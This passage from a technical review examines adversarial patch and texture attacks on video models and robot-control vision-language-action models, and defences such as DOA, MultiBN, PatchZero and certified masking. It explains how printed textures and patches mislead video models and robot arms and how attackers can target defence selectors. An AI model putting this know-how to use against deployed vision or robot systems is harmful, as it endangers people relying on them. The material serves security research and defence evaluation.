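| Trajectories, no alignment | 22.7% | 58.3% | 28.3% | 36.4% |
| Trajectories, no refinement | 22.7% | 65.0% | 30.0% | 39.2% |
| Full TARA | 26.1% | 67.1% | 30.0% | 41.1% |

Training along trajectories raises the average from 6.6% for the fixed version to 41.1%. The fixed version uses the same two losses but does little better than a black texture, which averages 4.4%. Alignment adds 4.7 points and refinement adds 1.9.

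An attacker can get most of the improvement from 6.6% to 41.1% by combining realistic motion with EOT, a much older method than TARA. Xia and colleagues gave every competing method the same trajectories as TARA, and EOT reaches 35.7% with them, so TARA's advantage over EOT is 5.4 percentage points.

A further digital test on V-JEPA2-L separated new video content from new camera paths, using 74 clips for each combination:

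| Content | Trajectories | Fixed position | EOT | TARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Seen in training | 17.6% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| Seen in training | New | 17.6% | 24.3% | 31.5% |
| New | Seen in training | 13.5% | 32.4% | 43.2% |
| New | New | 9.5% | 16.2% | 28.8% |

New content alone doesn't weaken TARA, but new trajectories reduce its success by 9 to 14 points. An attacker would therefore benefit more from recording varied camera movements than from collecting more scenes. This test also provides the strongest evidence for TARA over EOT, with TARA leading by 12.6 points when both the content and the trajectories are new.

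### From projection to print

For the physical test, Xia and colleagues printed the texture, attached it to roughly flat surfaces and filmed people performing actions. They compared these videos with the white-patch recordings used to obtain the homographies, because the white patch had the same size and position as the texture. In a separate human evaluation, people could still understand the actions.

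They tested printed textures only on V-JEPA2-L:

| Task | Printed EOT | Printed TARA |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | 28.6% | 32.1% |
| Recognising the action | 23.1% | 28.2% |

These results show that one printed texture can mislead a modern video model while the camera and objects move. TARA's lead over EOT is small, at 3.5 points for prediction and 5.1 for recognition. The percentages would fit samples as small as 28 clips for prediction and 39 for recognition, and in samples that small the leads would be one clip and two clips. The test is therefore stronger evidence that printed textures work than that TARA's textures work better than EOT's.

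The comparison with white patches is imperfect because the printed and white versions are filmed in separate takes. People never repeat an action exactly, so some labels might have changed without an adversarial pattern. Filming the white patch twice would show how often that happens. Another option is to control the movement more tightly. In physical tests of patches against detectors, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes using screens to set each patch's position, size and angle, and cardboard cut-outs to keep the subject's pose the same.

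In simulated tests, strong blur weakened TARA, especially for action prediction on EPIC-KITCHENS, while brightness changes, noise and JPEG compression had little effect. Xia and colleagues attribute the weakening to the loss of fine detail. A fast-moving object, an out-of-focus camera or a low-quality print could have a similar effect. Adding blur or a total variation penalty to the optimisation might help, but either could weaken the attack in sharp footage.

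The attacker also needs the model's weights. Xia and colleagues computed a separate texture for each model, and their printed results assume full access to V-JEPA2-L. These results don't establish that a texture made for one video model would work on another, or that an outsider could attack a commercial system.

### Patches that misdirect robots

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the can", and outputs movements for a robot. Patches that attack these models also have to work over many video frames, but the robot's mistakes change the frames that follow. A small error in the arm's direction can grow until the arm misses the object.

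Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, used a patch to attack OpenVLA, which describes each movement with seven numbers, each chosen from a fixed set of values. A standard attack that only causes a wrong choice may have little effect, because neighbouring values produce almost the same movement. Wang, Han and colleagues therefore pushed the choice towards the value farthest from the correct one. They also randomly rotated and skewed the patch during optimisation.

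In simulation, their strongest patches made the robot fail every task, compared with 23.5% of tasks without an attack. They then placed a patch in view of a fixed webcam and ran 100 trials with a real robot arm, covering grasping, placing and manipulating objects. The attack succeeded in just over 43% of trials.

Results labelled "physical" in this literature can come from a simulator. Wang, Han and colleagues also give results for a "physical setting", in which they computed the patches on recordings of real robots but tested them in a simulator. Lu, Yu and colleagues use the term the same way in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), which studies whether patches transfer between models. In their simulator tests, a patch computed on simulated data cut another model's average task success from 98.25% to 5.75%, and one computed on real recordings cut it to 40.25%.

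*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the surface of an object with a texture instead of a flat patch. A homography can't describe how a curved object looks as it turns, so the method uses a 3D renderer that provides gradients for the texture. A physics simulator supplies the background and the object's position. The method also gives more weight to moments when the scene changes quickly. In one example, grasping an object had a weight of 0.90, compared with 0.20 for the start of the task.

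The texture caused failure rates of up to 96.7% in simulation. For the physical test, Chen, Huang and colleagues 3D-printed the altered objects and ran each task 100 times with a real robot arm. The tasks failed in 66.8–67.6% of trials, compared with 49.8–56.6% for flat patches optimised with EOT. The result supports altering an object's whole surface, but the rates include any failures that would have happened without an attack.

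Two other attacks used printed patches against real robot arms. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that an 18 cm square patch facing an overhead camera reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a targeted attack with a patch on a wall. The arm was told to pick up a toy bee but picked up a watch in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an earlier method. The improvement may come from repeatedly updating the attack's goal during optimisation to match where the robot has moved under the current patch, but 15 trials are too few to be sure.

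These success rates are mostly higher than TARA's, but they don't show that robots are easier to fool than video classifiers. A robot task fails if the arm makes one serious mistake, while TARA must change the label of a whole clip. Several of the robot tests also used a fixed camera and a patch that stayed in one place, so the attacker knew more about what the camera would see. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) addresses changing positions by attaching one shared patch to the objects in a task and calculating its perspective and visibility from two cameras. The attack worked on five robot-control models, including some not used to compute the patch.

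## Training on rectangles, and other defences for images and video

Most of the models attacked so far were trained only on ordinary pictures. Wu and colleagues, who introduced ROA, also proposed training models on pictures that contain the attack's rectangles. They tested the resulting models in digital simulation. Other researchers try to erase the adversarial pattern before classification, or to prove that no patch of a given size can change the label.

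### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that still give a low loss after an attacker has done as much damage to each image as the rules allow:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + d), y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the developer solves the outer minimisation. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on a clean image and 5.2 on the worst altered version, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.9. Ordinary training favours the first model, while adversarial training favours the second. This is one reason robust models often lose some accuracy on clean images.

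At each training step, the developer approximates the inner maximum by running an attack such as PGD on the current model, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The developer runs a new attack at the next step because the weights have changed.

Defence against occlusion attacks (DOA) keeps the outer problem and replaces the faint change d with a rectangle:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over s and p of L(f((1 − Mₛ)·x + Mₛ·p), y) ]

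ROA approximates this maximum by choosing the position s first and then the pattern p. On faces, Wu and colleagues trained for five passes through the images, compared with 30 for the l-infinity version.

### Why training on faint changes is not enough

Before proposing DOA, Wu and colleagues tried two established defences against simulated spectacles and stickers. One was adversarial training with an l-infinity limit. Training failed when it started at a limit of 16 levels, so for the larger limits they began at 4 and doubled the limit in stages. The other was randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the image many times and takes the most common label:

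g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + noise) = c)

The defence classified 1,000 noisy copies of each image and chose the most common label. A small adversarial change tends to get lost in the noise, so it rarely alters the result.

Neither defence worked well against the spectacles. The most robust l-infinity model classified fewer than 40% of faces correctly under a strong attack, and fewer than 70% without one. With smoothing, accuracy was below 20% even under fairly weak attacks.

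These defences probably failed because they trained models on the wrong kind of change, rather than because faint changes are too hard to learn to resist. The training did protect against faint changes. When 20 steps of PGD could alter every pixel by up to 8 levels, a face model trained in stages on changes of up to 16 levels kept 73.62% accuracy, while an undefended model got every image wrong.

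The spectacles also change the image much more than the l2 attacks on which smoothing did well. They cover about 3,260 pixels, or 9,780 colour values. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, if the attacker changes each value by half its range, the l2 norm of the change is 0.5 × √9,780, or about 49. Those l2 attacks had a norm of at most 3.

### Stop signs with simulated stickers

The next test used 40 images of stop signs and the sticker positions from Eykholt and colleagues' attack. Wu and colleagues optimised the colours of the stickers for up to 1,000 steps and counted any wrong label as a failure. The second column gives accuracy on all 16 types of sign without an attack, and the other columns cover only the stop signs.

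| Model | All signs, no attack | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.69% | 100% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| L-infinity training, up to 16 levels | 96.95% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.22% | 100% | 70% | 64.5% | 62.5% |
| DOA, gradient search | 95.82% | 100% | 85% | 85.5% | 84% |
| DOA, exhaustive search | 92.51% | 100% | 92% | 92% | 90.5% |

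DOA is clearly the best defence here, but its most robust version lowers accuracy on ordinary signs by about six percentage points, or roughly 71 more mistakes on the 1,148 validation images. The version with the gradient search is somewhat less robust but makes fewer of these mistakes.

The 90.5% is also the best result from 16 versions of DOA, which combine two rectangle shapes, two search methods and four lengths of PGD. Their accuracy after 1,000 steps ranged from 71% to 90.5%, with an average of about 81%. With only 40 signs, picking the best version probably overstates DOA's accuracy a little. Even the weakest version did better than smoothing, so the conclusion doesn't depend on this choice.

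More PGD steps during training did not reliably improve accuracy. With 10-by-5 rectangles and the exhaustive search, accuracy was 71% for 7 steps, 85% for 20 and 73.5% for 50. The stickers in the test were small rectangles, like those used in training, so they are an easier test of DOA than the spectacles are. Wu and colleagues found that DOA also did much better than the older defences on spectacles, which is better evidence that the training carries over to other shapes.

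### Face patches of increasing size

Wu and colleagues then tested universal square patches, which they computed from 27 face images and pasted digitally at random positions and angles. The table shows accuracy by the share of the image the patch covers. The rectangles used in training covered about 10% of the image.

| Face model | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.30% | 80.69% | 41.21% | 19.41% | 9.76% | 5.75% |
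| L-infinity training, up to 16 levels | 94.15% | 48.26% | 34.38% | 28.85% | 23.54% | 19.02% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.83% | 61.99% | 36.26% | 33.80% | 24.68% | 16.02% |
| DOA, 100-by-50 rectangles | 99.30% | 98.72% | 97.83% | 97.18% | 81.24% | 24.19% |
| DOA, 70-by-70 squares | 99.41% | 98.37% | 97.29% | 96.53% | 63.23% | 44.14% |

The protection extends to patches 1.5 times the size of the training rectangles, then drops sharply for larger ones. A patch covering 25% of the image is 112 pixels wide and can hide most of a face, so a plain grey square might also cause some of the failures at that size. Against the smallest patches, the two older defences do worse than no defence.

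Accuracy falls more gradually on traffic signs. A model trained on rectangles of about 5% was 81.79% accurate with patches of 15% and 58.71% accurate with patches of 25%, compared with 40.68% and 22.47% for the undefended model.

The 97.18% was measured against a universal patch, a single pattern that had to work on every face from random positions, so it doesn't show how the model would do against the strongest patch. ROA fits a rectangle to each image. At 10% coverage, the universal patch left the undefended model 41.21% accurate, while in Li and Ji's tests ROA succeeded against an ordinary face model on 99.6% of images.

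### Are these figures a lower bound?

Blur, glare and distance can weaken a real sticker attack, but they also make the sign itself harder to recognise. Wu and colleagues consider only the first effect when they call their results a lower bound on robustness to real stickers. If a camera's pictures are so poor that the model recognises only 85% of clean stop signs, its accuracy on signs with a harmless sticker will also be about 85%, below the supposed bound of 90.5%. The test images give little idea of how much poor pictures reduce accuracy, because Wu and colleagues chose the sign types with the best picture quality, partly to avoid very blurry examples.

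A true lower bound would also need the strongest possible digital attack. The 90.5% was measured with one arrangement of stickers and one optimiser, so accuracy under the strongest digital attack may be lower. Accuracy under a real attack may be higher than that worst case, but could still be above or below 90.5%.

If someone printed these stickers and photographed them clearly, they would probably do no more damage than the simulated ones. To test this, a researcher could photograph each sign without stickers, with blank stickers and with crafted ones, all from the same positions. The difference in results between the last two would show how much damage the pattern does.

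### Separate normalisation for each kind of attack

On video, DOA's idea helps against rectangles but leaves the model open to other attacks. Lo and Patel wanted one network that could resist faint changes, rectangles, borders and scattered pixels. They argue that training on a mixture goes wrong partly because of batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each internal feature z:

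output = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's average and standard deviation over the training data, and the network learns γ and β. Suppose a feature has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean videos, and 6 and 3 on attacked ones. An equal mixture has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. A clean value of 3 is one standard deviation above the clean average, but normalising it with the mixture's statistics gives (3 − 4) / 3 = −0.33. Later layers therefore receive a below-average value, even though the feature was above average for a clean video.

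Lo and Patel's defence, MultiBN, gives the network three normalisation branches. One is for clean videos, one for faint changes and one for rectangles. All other weights are shared, so the network grows only slightly. A second, smaller video network, the selector, examines the input and produces three weights ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ that add up to 1. The features passed on are

ρ₁·z₁ + ρ₂·z₂ + ρ₃·z₃

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the outputs of the branches. If the selector is confident that it has found a rectangle, ρ₃ is close to 1 and the third branch dominates. Training combines the loss for the action label with a tenth of the loss for the selector's answer, on clean videos and both kinds of attacked video. MultiBN never trains on borders or scattered pixels, which serve as unforeseen attacks.

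### Training on rectangles helps against borders, but not the reverse

Lo and Patel first trained ordinary networks on one attack at a time to see how well robustness carries over to other attacks. The table gives digital, white-box results for 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF-101, with the same attack settings as in the tests of undefended networks.

| Trained on | No attack | Faint changes | Rectangles | Border | Scattered pixels |
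|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint changes | 78.6% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 67.1% |
| Rectangles | 82.6% | 12.5% | 69.0% | 54.0% | 17.6% |
| Border | 84.6% | 7.1% | 3.9% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Scattered pixels | 83.5% | 36.9% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 69.5% |

Training on rectangles gives 54.0% accuracy against borders, while training on borders gives only 3.9% against rectangles. Lo and Patel group the two attacks together because they assume that both produce similar distributions of data. That assumption can't explain this result by itself, because similarity is symmetric. If it were the only factor, training on either attack should give some benefit against the other.

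The positions of the patterns may explain more. A 30-by-30 rectangle placed at random in a 112-by-112 video frame overlaps the outer ten pixels about 42% of the time, so a network trained on rectangles sees crafted patterns both at the edge and in the middle. A border is always at the edge, so a network trained on borders can succeed by learning to ignore that strip, which does not help against a rectangle on the person performing the action. This would fit the border-trained network's small drop in accuracy under border attacks, from 84.6% to 80.5%. Training networks on rectangles confined to the edge would test the idea. If it is right, those networks should resist borders but fail against rectangles in the middle.

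### What MultiBN achieves

The next table compares the complete MultiBN with other ways of training on faint changes and rectangles together. "Sum of losses" adds the losses from both attacks, "worst attack" uses whichever attack causes the higher loss, and "worst step" makes that choice at every step of the attack. Lo and Patel included clean videos in the training for all three. The last column is the share of videos that the network labels correctly both without an attack and under every one of the four attacks, applied separately.

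| Method | No attack | Faint changes | Rectangles | Border | Scattered pixels | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Sum of losses | 68.9% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 18.5% | 49.6% | 17.3% |
| Worst attack | 72.8% | 32.5% | 31.0% | 5.8% | 49.4% | 5.5% |
| Worst step | 70.2% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 56.0% | 0.7% |
| MultiBN | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% | 34.8% |

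MultiBN's 34.8% is about twice the next best result, but accuracy on clean videos falls by 14.8 percentage points, from 89.0% to 74.2%. If only rectangles and borders matter, plain training on rectangles is the better choice, since it is about ten points more accurate against both attacks and is 82.6% accurate on clean videos.

The selector causes part of the loss. When Lo and Patel picked the correct branch by hand, clean accuracy was 83.7% and the network was right every time on 40.7% of videos. Results also depend heavily on the dataset. On HMDB-51, MultiBN was 7.8% accurate against borders and right every time on only 5.0% of videos. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it lost almost no clean accuracy and reached 36.9%.

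A selector gives the attacker something new to aim at. When Lo and Patel deliberately sent rectangles through the branch for faint changes, and computed the attack for that branch, accuracy fell from 65.6% to 7.7%. For borders it fell from 57.0% to 1.9%. They therefore tried an adaptive attack that tries to mislead the selector as well:

maximise over d: L(f(x + d), y) + λ · L_selector(x + d)

The second term is the selector's loss on the true type of attack. The ordinary attack, with λ = 0, was the strongest, and the attack became weaker as λ moved away from zero in either direction. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because the formula rewards any mistake by the selector, and an attacker would do better to push the selector towards the most vulnerable branch. The rectangles were also placed at random, and the main tests used only five PGD steps, so MultiBN's accuracy against a more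 careful attacker could be lower.

### Finding the patch and painting over it

Xu, Xiao and colleagues, in *PatchZero*, leave the classifier alone and clean its input. A second network estimates for each pixel the probability that nobody has tampered with it. A threshold of 0.5 turns these probabilities into a mask M, with 1 for a clean pixel and 0 for a suspicious one, and the defence fills the suspicious pixels with the dataset's average colour:

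x′ = M·x + (1 − M)·average colour

It also enlarges the suspicious area by a few pixels, because the detector sometimes misses the edges of a patch.

The detector is also a neural network, so an attacker may be able to fool it. The threshold makes this harder to test because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so Xu and colleagues replace it with a smooth sigmoid curve when they calculate the attack's gradients. They first train the detector on patches aimed only at the classifier, because an untrained detector would give misleading gradients to an attack on both networks. They then train it on patches aimed at both.

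The following digital results are for ImageNet photographs with patches covering 2% of the image. AutoPGD adjusts its own step size, but was allowed smaller colour changes than PGD. "Perfect erasing" means the defence was given the patch's location.

| Defence | No attack | PGD patch | AutoPGD patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.62% | 14.35% | 9.40% |
| Perfect erasing | 81.60% | 81.42% | 81.34% |
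| PatchZero, attack ignores the detector | 81.47% | 75.60% | 76.80% |
| PatchZero, attack includes the detector | 81.48% | 55.46% | 70.02% |
| PatchCleanser | 80.54% | 64.30% | 63.57% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise PatchZero's lead over PatchCleanser, a masking defence with a mathematical guarantee. Against PGD, PatchZero leads only when the attacker ignores its detector; otherwise it trails by about nine points. However, PatchZero is much faster, processing the whole ImageNet validation set in 12 minutes, compared with 758 for PatchCleanser.

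For video, Xu and colleagues used 202 test videos from UCF-101. The patch stayed in one position throughout each video, so it resembles a sticker filmed by a still camera more than the jumping rectangles do. Every attack on PatchZero included the detector.

| Defence | No attack | PGD, 5% patch | PGD, 10% patch | AutoPGD, 5% patch | AutoPGD, 10% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.55% | 8.42% | 3.96% | 18.81% | 0.00% |
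| Video compression | 94.55% | 21.29% | 6.44% | 12.87% | 0.99% |
| PatchZero | 94.55% | 81.68% | 82.67% | 73.27% | 76.24% |

PatchZero keeps most of a classifier's accuracy under attack and loses none on clean videos. The gap between it and MultiBN is probably smaller than the almost 20 points that Xu and colleagues argue for, because their classifier was far more accurate to begin with than the one MultiBN protected. PatchZero keeps between 77% and 86% of its clean accuracy against 5% patches, and MultiBN keeps 79% against rectangles of 7.2%. The attacks differ too much for a firm ranking.

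The method depends on patches looking unlike natural pictures. Xu and colleagues show a case where the detector missed a patch with a texture similar to the background. The video patches by Jiang and colleagues consist of real footage, so they would probably cause the same problem. Erasing a patch also can't help when the patch hides the object itself.

### Checking whether video frames agree

Neighbouring video frames should show nearly the same thing, and *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect attacks. According to *PAT*, a later work on detecting adversarial videos, the method estimates how objects move between frames and uses that motion to construct the current frame from the previous one. It then compares the model's outputs for the constructed and real frames. A faint pattern computed separately for each frame is usually lost in this reconstruction, so the outputs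 differ.

The check takes about 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. Xiao and colleagues also report that the detection rate hardly changed when the attacker knew about the detector and used expectation over transformation against it. However, they kept the l2 norm of the changes small because they reasoned that people would notice larger ones. This limit excludes conspicuous rectangles and borders.

A constant border would probably pass the temporal consistency check. It doesn't move, so the reconstruction copies it exactly, and the model can give the same wrong label every time. A printed sticker moves with its surface, so the estimated motion would carry it along. The method should work better against a rectangle that jumps and changes colour in every frame, but such a rectangle can't be printed. Temporal consistency is therefore a poor defence against the patterns that are easiest to use in practice,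 though testing it on them would be straightforward.

Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, try to repair adversarial videos as well as detect them. According to Lo and Patel, the method rebuilds each altered video frame from clean neighbours and then removes the remaining noise, but the evaluation covers only black-box attacks. If an attack puts a border on every video frame, there are no clean neighbours to use.

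### A guarantee from masking

Certified defences try to end the cycle of new attacks and new defences by proving that no patch of a given size can change the label. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this by covering parts of the image. If a cover hides the whole patch, the classifier receives no adversarial pixels. The difficulty is knowing which of the resulting labels to trust.

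Take a strip of 20 pixels that shows a stop sign, with a patch two pixels wide at an unknown place. The defence uses four masks, each six pixels wide:

| Mask | Pixels covered |
|---|---|
| A | 1–6 |
| B | 6–11 |
| C | 11–16 |
| D | 15–20 |

Neighbouring masks overlap by at least one pixel, so any two-pixel patch fits inside at least one of them. To guarantee this for a patch of width p, masks placed s pixels apart must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. Here the minimum is 2 + 5 − 1 = 6 pixels.

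Suppose the patch is on pixels 8 and 9 and makes the model output "yield". Only mask B removes the patch. The next table shows the label for each first mask, then the labels after adding a second mask.

| First mask | Alone | Add A | Add B | Add C | Add D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yield | yield | stop | yield | yield |
| B | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| C | yield | yield | stop | yield | yield |
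| D | yield | yield | stop | yield | yield |

A simple vote over the first masks would choose "yield". PatchCleanser instead takes B, the mask that disagrees with the majority, and adds each of the other masks to it. All the resulting predictions are "stop", so it returns "stop". If a disagreeing mask had left the patch in place, adding B would have changed the prediction and PatchCleanser would have rejected that mask.

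The guarantee requires only that the model labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. In this example, that means checking ten cases, four with a single mask and six with two different ones. If all are correct, the attacker can't make the first-round labels agree on a wrong answer, because the model always gives the right label under B. A wrong label can't pass the second round either, because one of the added masks is always B. If the majority label is wrong, the label under B differs from it and passes the second round, so PatchCleanser returns the label under B.

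On ImageNet, 62.1% of test images meet the condition for a square patch covering 2% of the picture, and clean accuracy is 83.9%. No attack confined to such a patch can push accuracy on the test set below 62.1%, so this is a real lower bound, unlike the DOA figures. The bound applies to stored images, because the proof assumes that every pixel outside the patch is unchanged. It does not cover a shadow or reflection from a printed sticker.

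### Certified defences in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently tried to make masking faster and to extend the guarantee to images that arrive with a patch already on them. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks, arranged so that each possible patch lies inside exactly k of them. Its reported certified accuracy on ImageNet is 75.5% for a 2% patch, 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

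The comparison may not be fair, because their proofs concern whether the masks cover the patch, not whether the final vote is safe. When the answers disagree, the defence returns a label that appears exactly k times. Suppose six of 36 masks hide the patch, and those six answers are "stop". An attacker who changes exactly six of the other 30 answers to "yield" and leaves the rest alone creates a wrong label that meets the rule. Such precise control may be hard to achieve, but a certificate has to hold against an attacker who manages it. PatchCleanser's second round is designed to settle this kind of disagreement, so the 75.5% shouldn't be treated as the same guarantee as the 62.1%.

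PatchCleanser's certificate applies only to a clean test image with a known label, but a system in use doesn't know whether its input already contains a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that the usual masking test can never certify an image whose predicted label has been changed by a patch. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, so the masked versions can't all match the changed label.

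Their own method uses up to four masks. If an image fails the first test, the method searches for one mask after which any three further masks leave the label unchanged. It needs the extra masks because the certificate has to hold for every image that differs from the input by one patch, and if the input already has a patch, some of those images have two.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet photographs with digital patches. Of the images where the patch fooled the unprotected model, MRCert returned and certified the correct label for 35.1% when the patch was 16 pixels wide (0.5% of the image) and 24.8% when it was 32 pixels wide (2%). PatchCURE, an efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. On clean images, MRCert was 81.3% accurate, about ten points better than VOT-CrossCert, a defence that classifies images from many partial views. These results are an advance, but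 users would receive certificates for only a minority of attacked images. A certificate also shows only that a patch hasn't changed the model's label, which may have been wrong for the clean image.

Defences for video are less developed than those for images. Lyu and colleagues leave video to future work, along with patches of unknown size. If a patch stays in one place, a defender could use the same masks in every frame, and a complete check with 36 masks would take 666 runs of the video network. If the patch can be in a different place in each of 16 frames, there are 36^16, or about 8 × 10^24, ways to choose just the first set of masks. A sticker on a moving object is between these extremes, because its position in one frame limits where it can be in the next.

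The closest recent extension, *CertVLA* (2026), applies PatchCleanser's masks to vision-language-action models, which control robots. It accepts the movement predicted under one mask only if adding each second mask in turn gives a consistent prediction. It then combines these checks into a certificate for a whole episode, which does not show whether the robot completes the task.

### What a border does to these defences

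Of these teams, only Lo and Patel tested a border, and theirs was wide and changed over time. An attacker has far fewer values to choose in a thin, constant border, so rectangle-trained networks would probably resist one better than the 54.0% implies.

PatchZero's detector classifies individual pixels, so its design doesn't require a compact patch. Xu and colleagues trained one version only on squares and found that it also removed diamonds, octagons and other rectangles in an object-detection test. A border differs more from a square, because it is thin and touches all four sides of the picture. A one-pixel border consists entirely of the edge pixels that the detector is most likely to miss. Adding borders to the training data would be easy, and erasing one would remove little of the picture, or none if the border lies outside the original.

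Certified defences that use solid rectangular masks fail completely against adversarial framing, because the only rectangle that contains the whole border is the full image. Treating the border as four separate strips doesn't help much, because according to Zhou and colleagues, neither PatchCURE nor VOT-CrossCert can certify any 224-by-224 image against even two 48-by-48-pixel patches.

However, a mask can have any shape. Xiang and colleagues' proof requires only that some mask covers every pixel the attacker may change, so a defender could add one ring-shaped mask to the usual set. With 36 rectangles, this would raise the number of cases to check from 666 to 703. The new pairs of masks would hide more of the picture, so fewer images would pass.

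A simpler defence against borders alone is to crop the edges, because a border's position is known in advance. Cropping ten pixels from every side removes any border up to that width. The high accuracy of the border-trained video network suggests that many actions are recognisable without the edges.

Cropping is weak because the attacker can make the border wider. Unlike a larger sticker, which hides more of the object, a wider border outside the picture only makes the content smaller on the screen. An upload filter could check several crops of different sizes and flag the video if any looks forbidden. The attacker would then have to fool the filter on every crop, including those with no border left. The extra checks would produce more false alarms, however.
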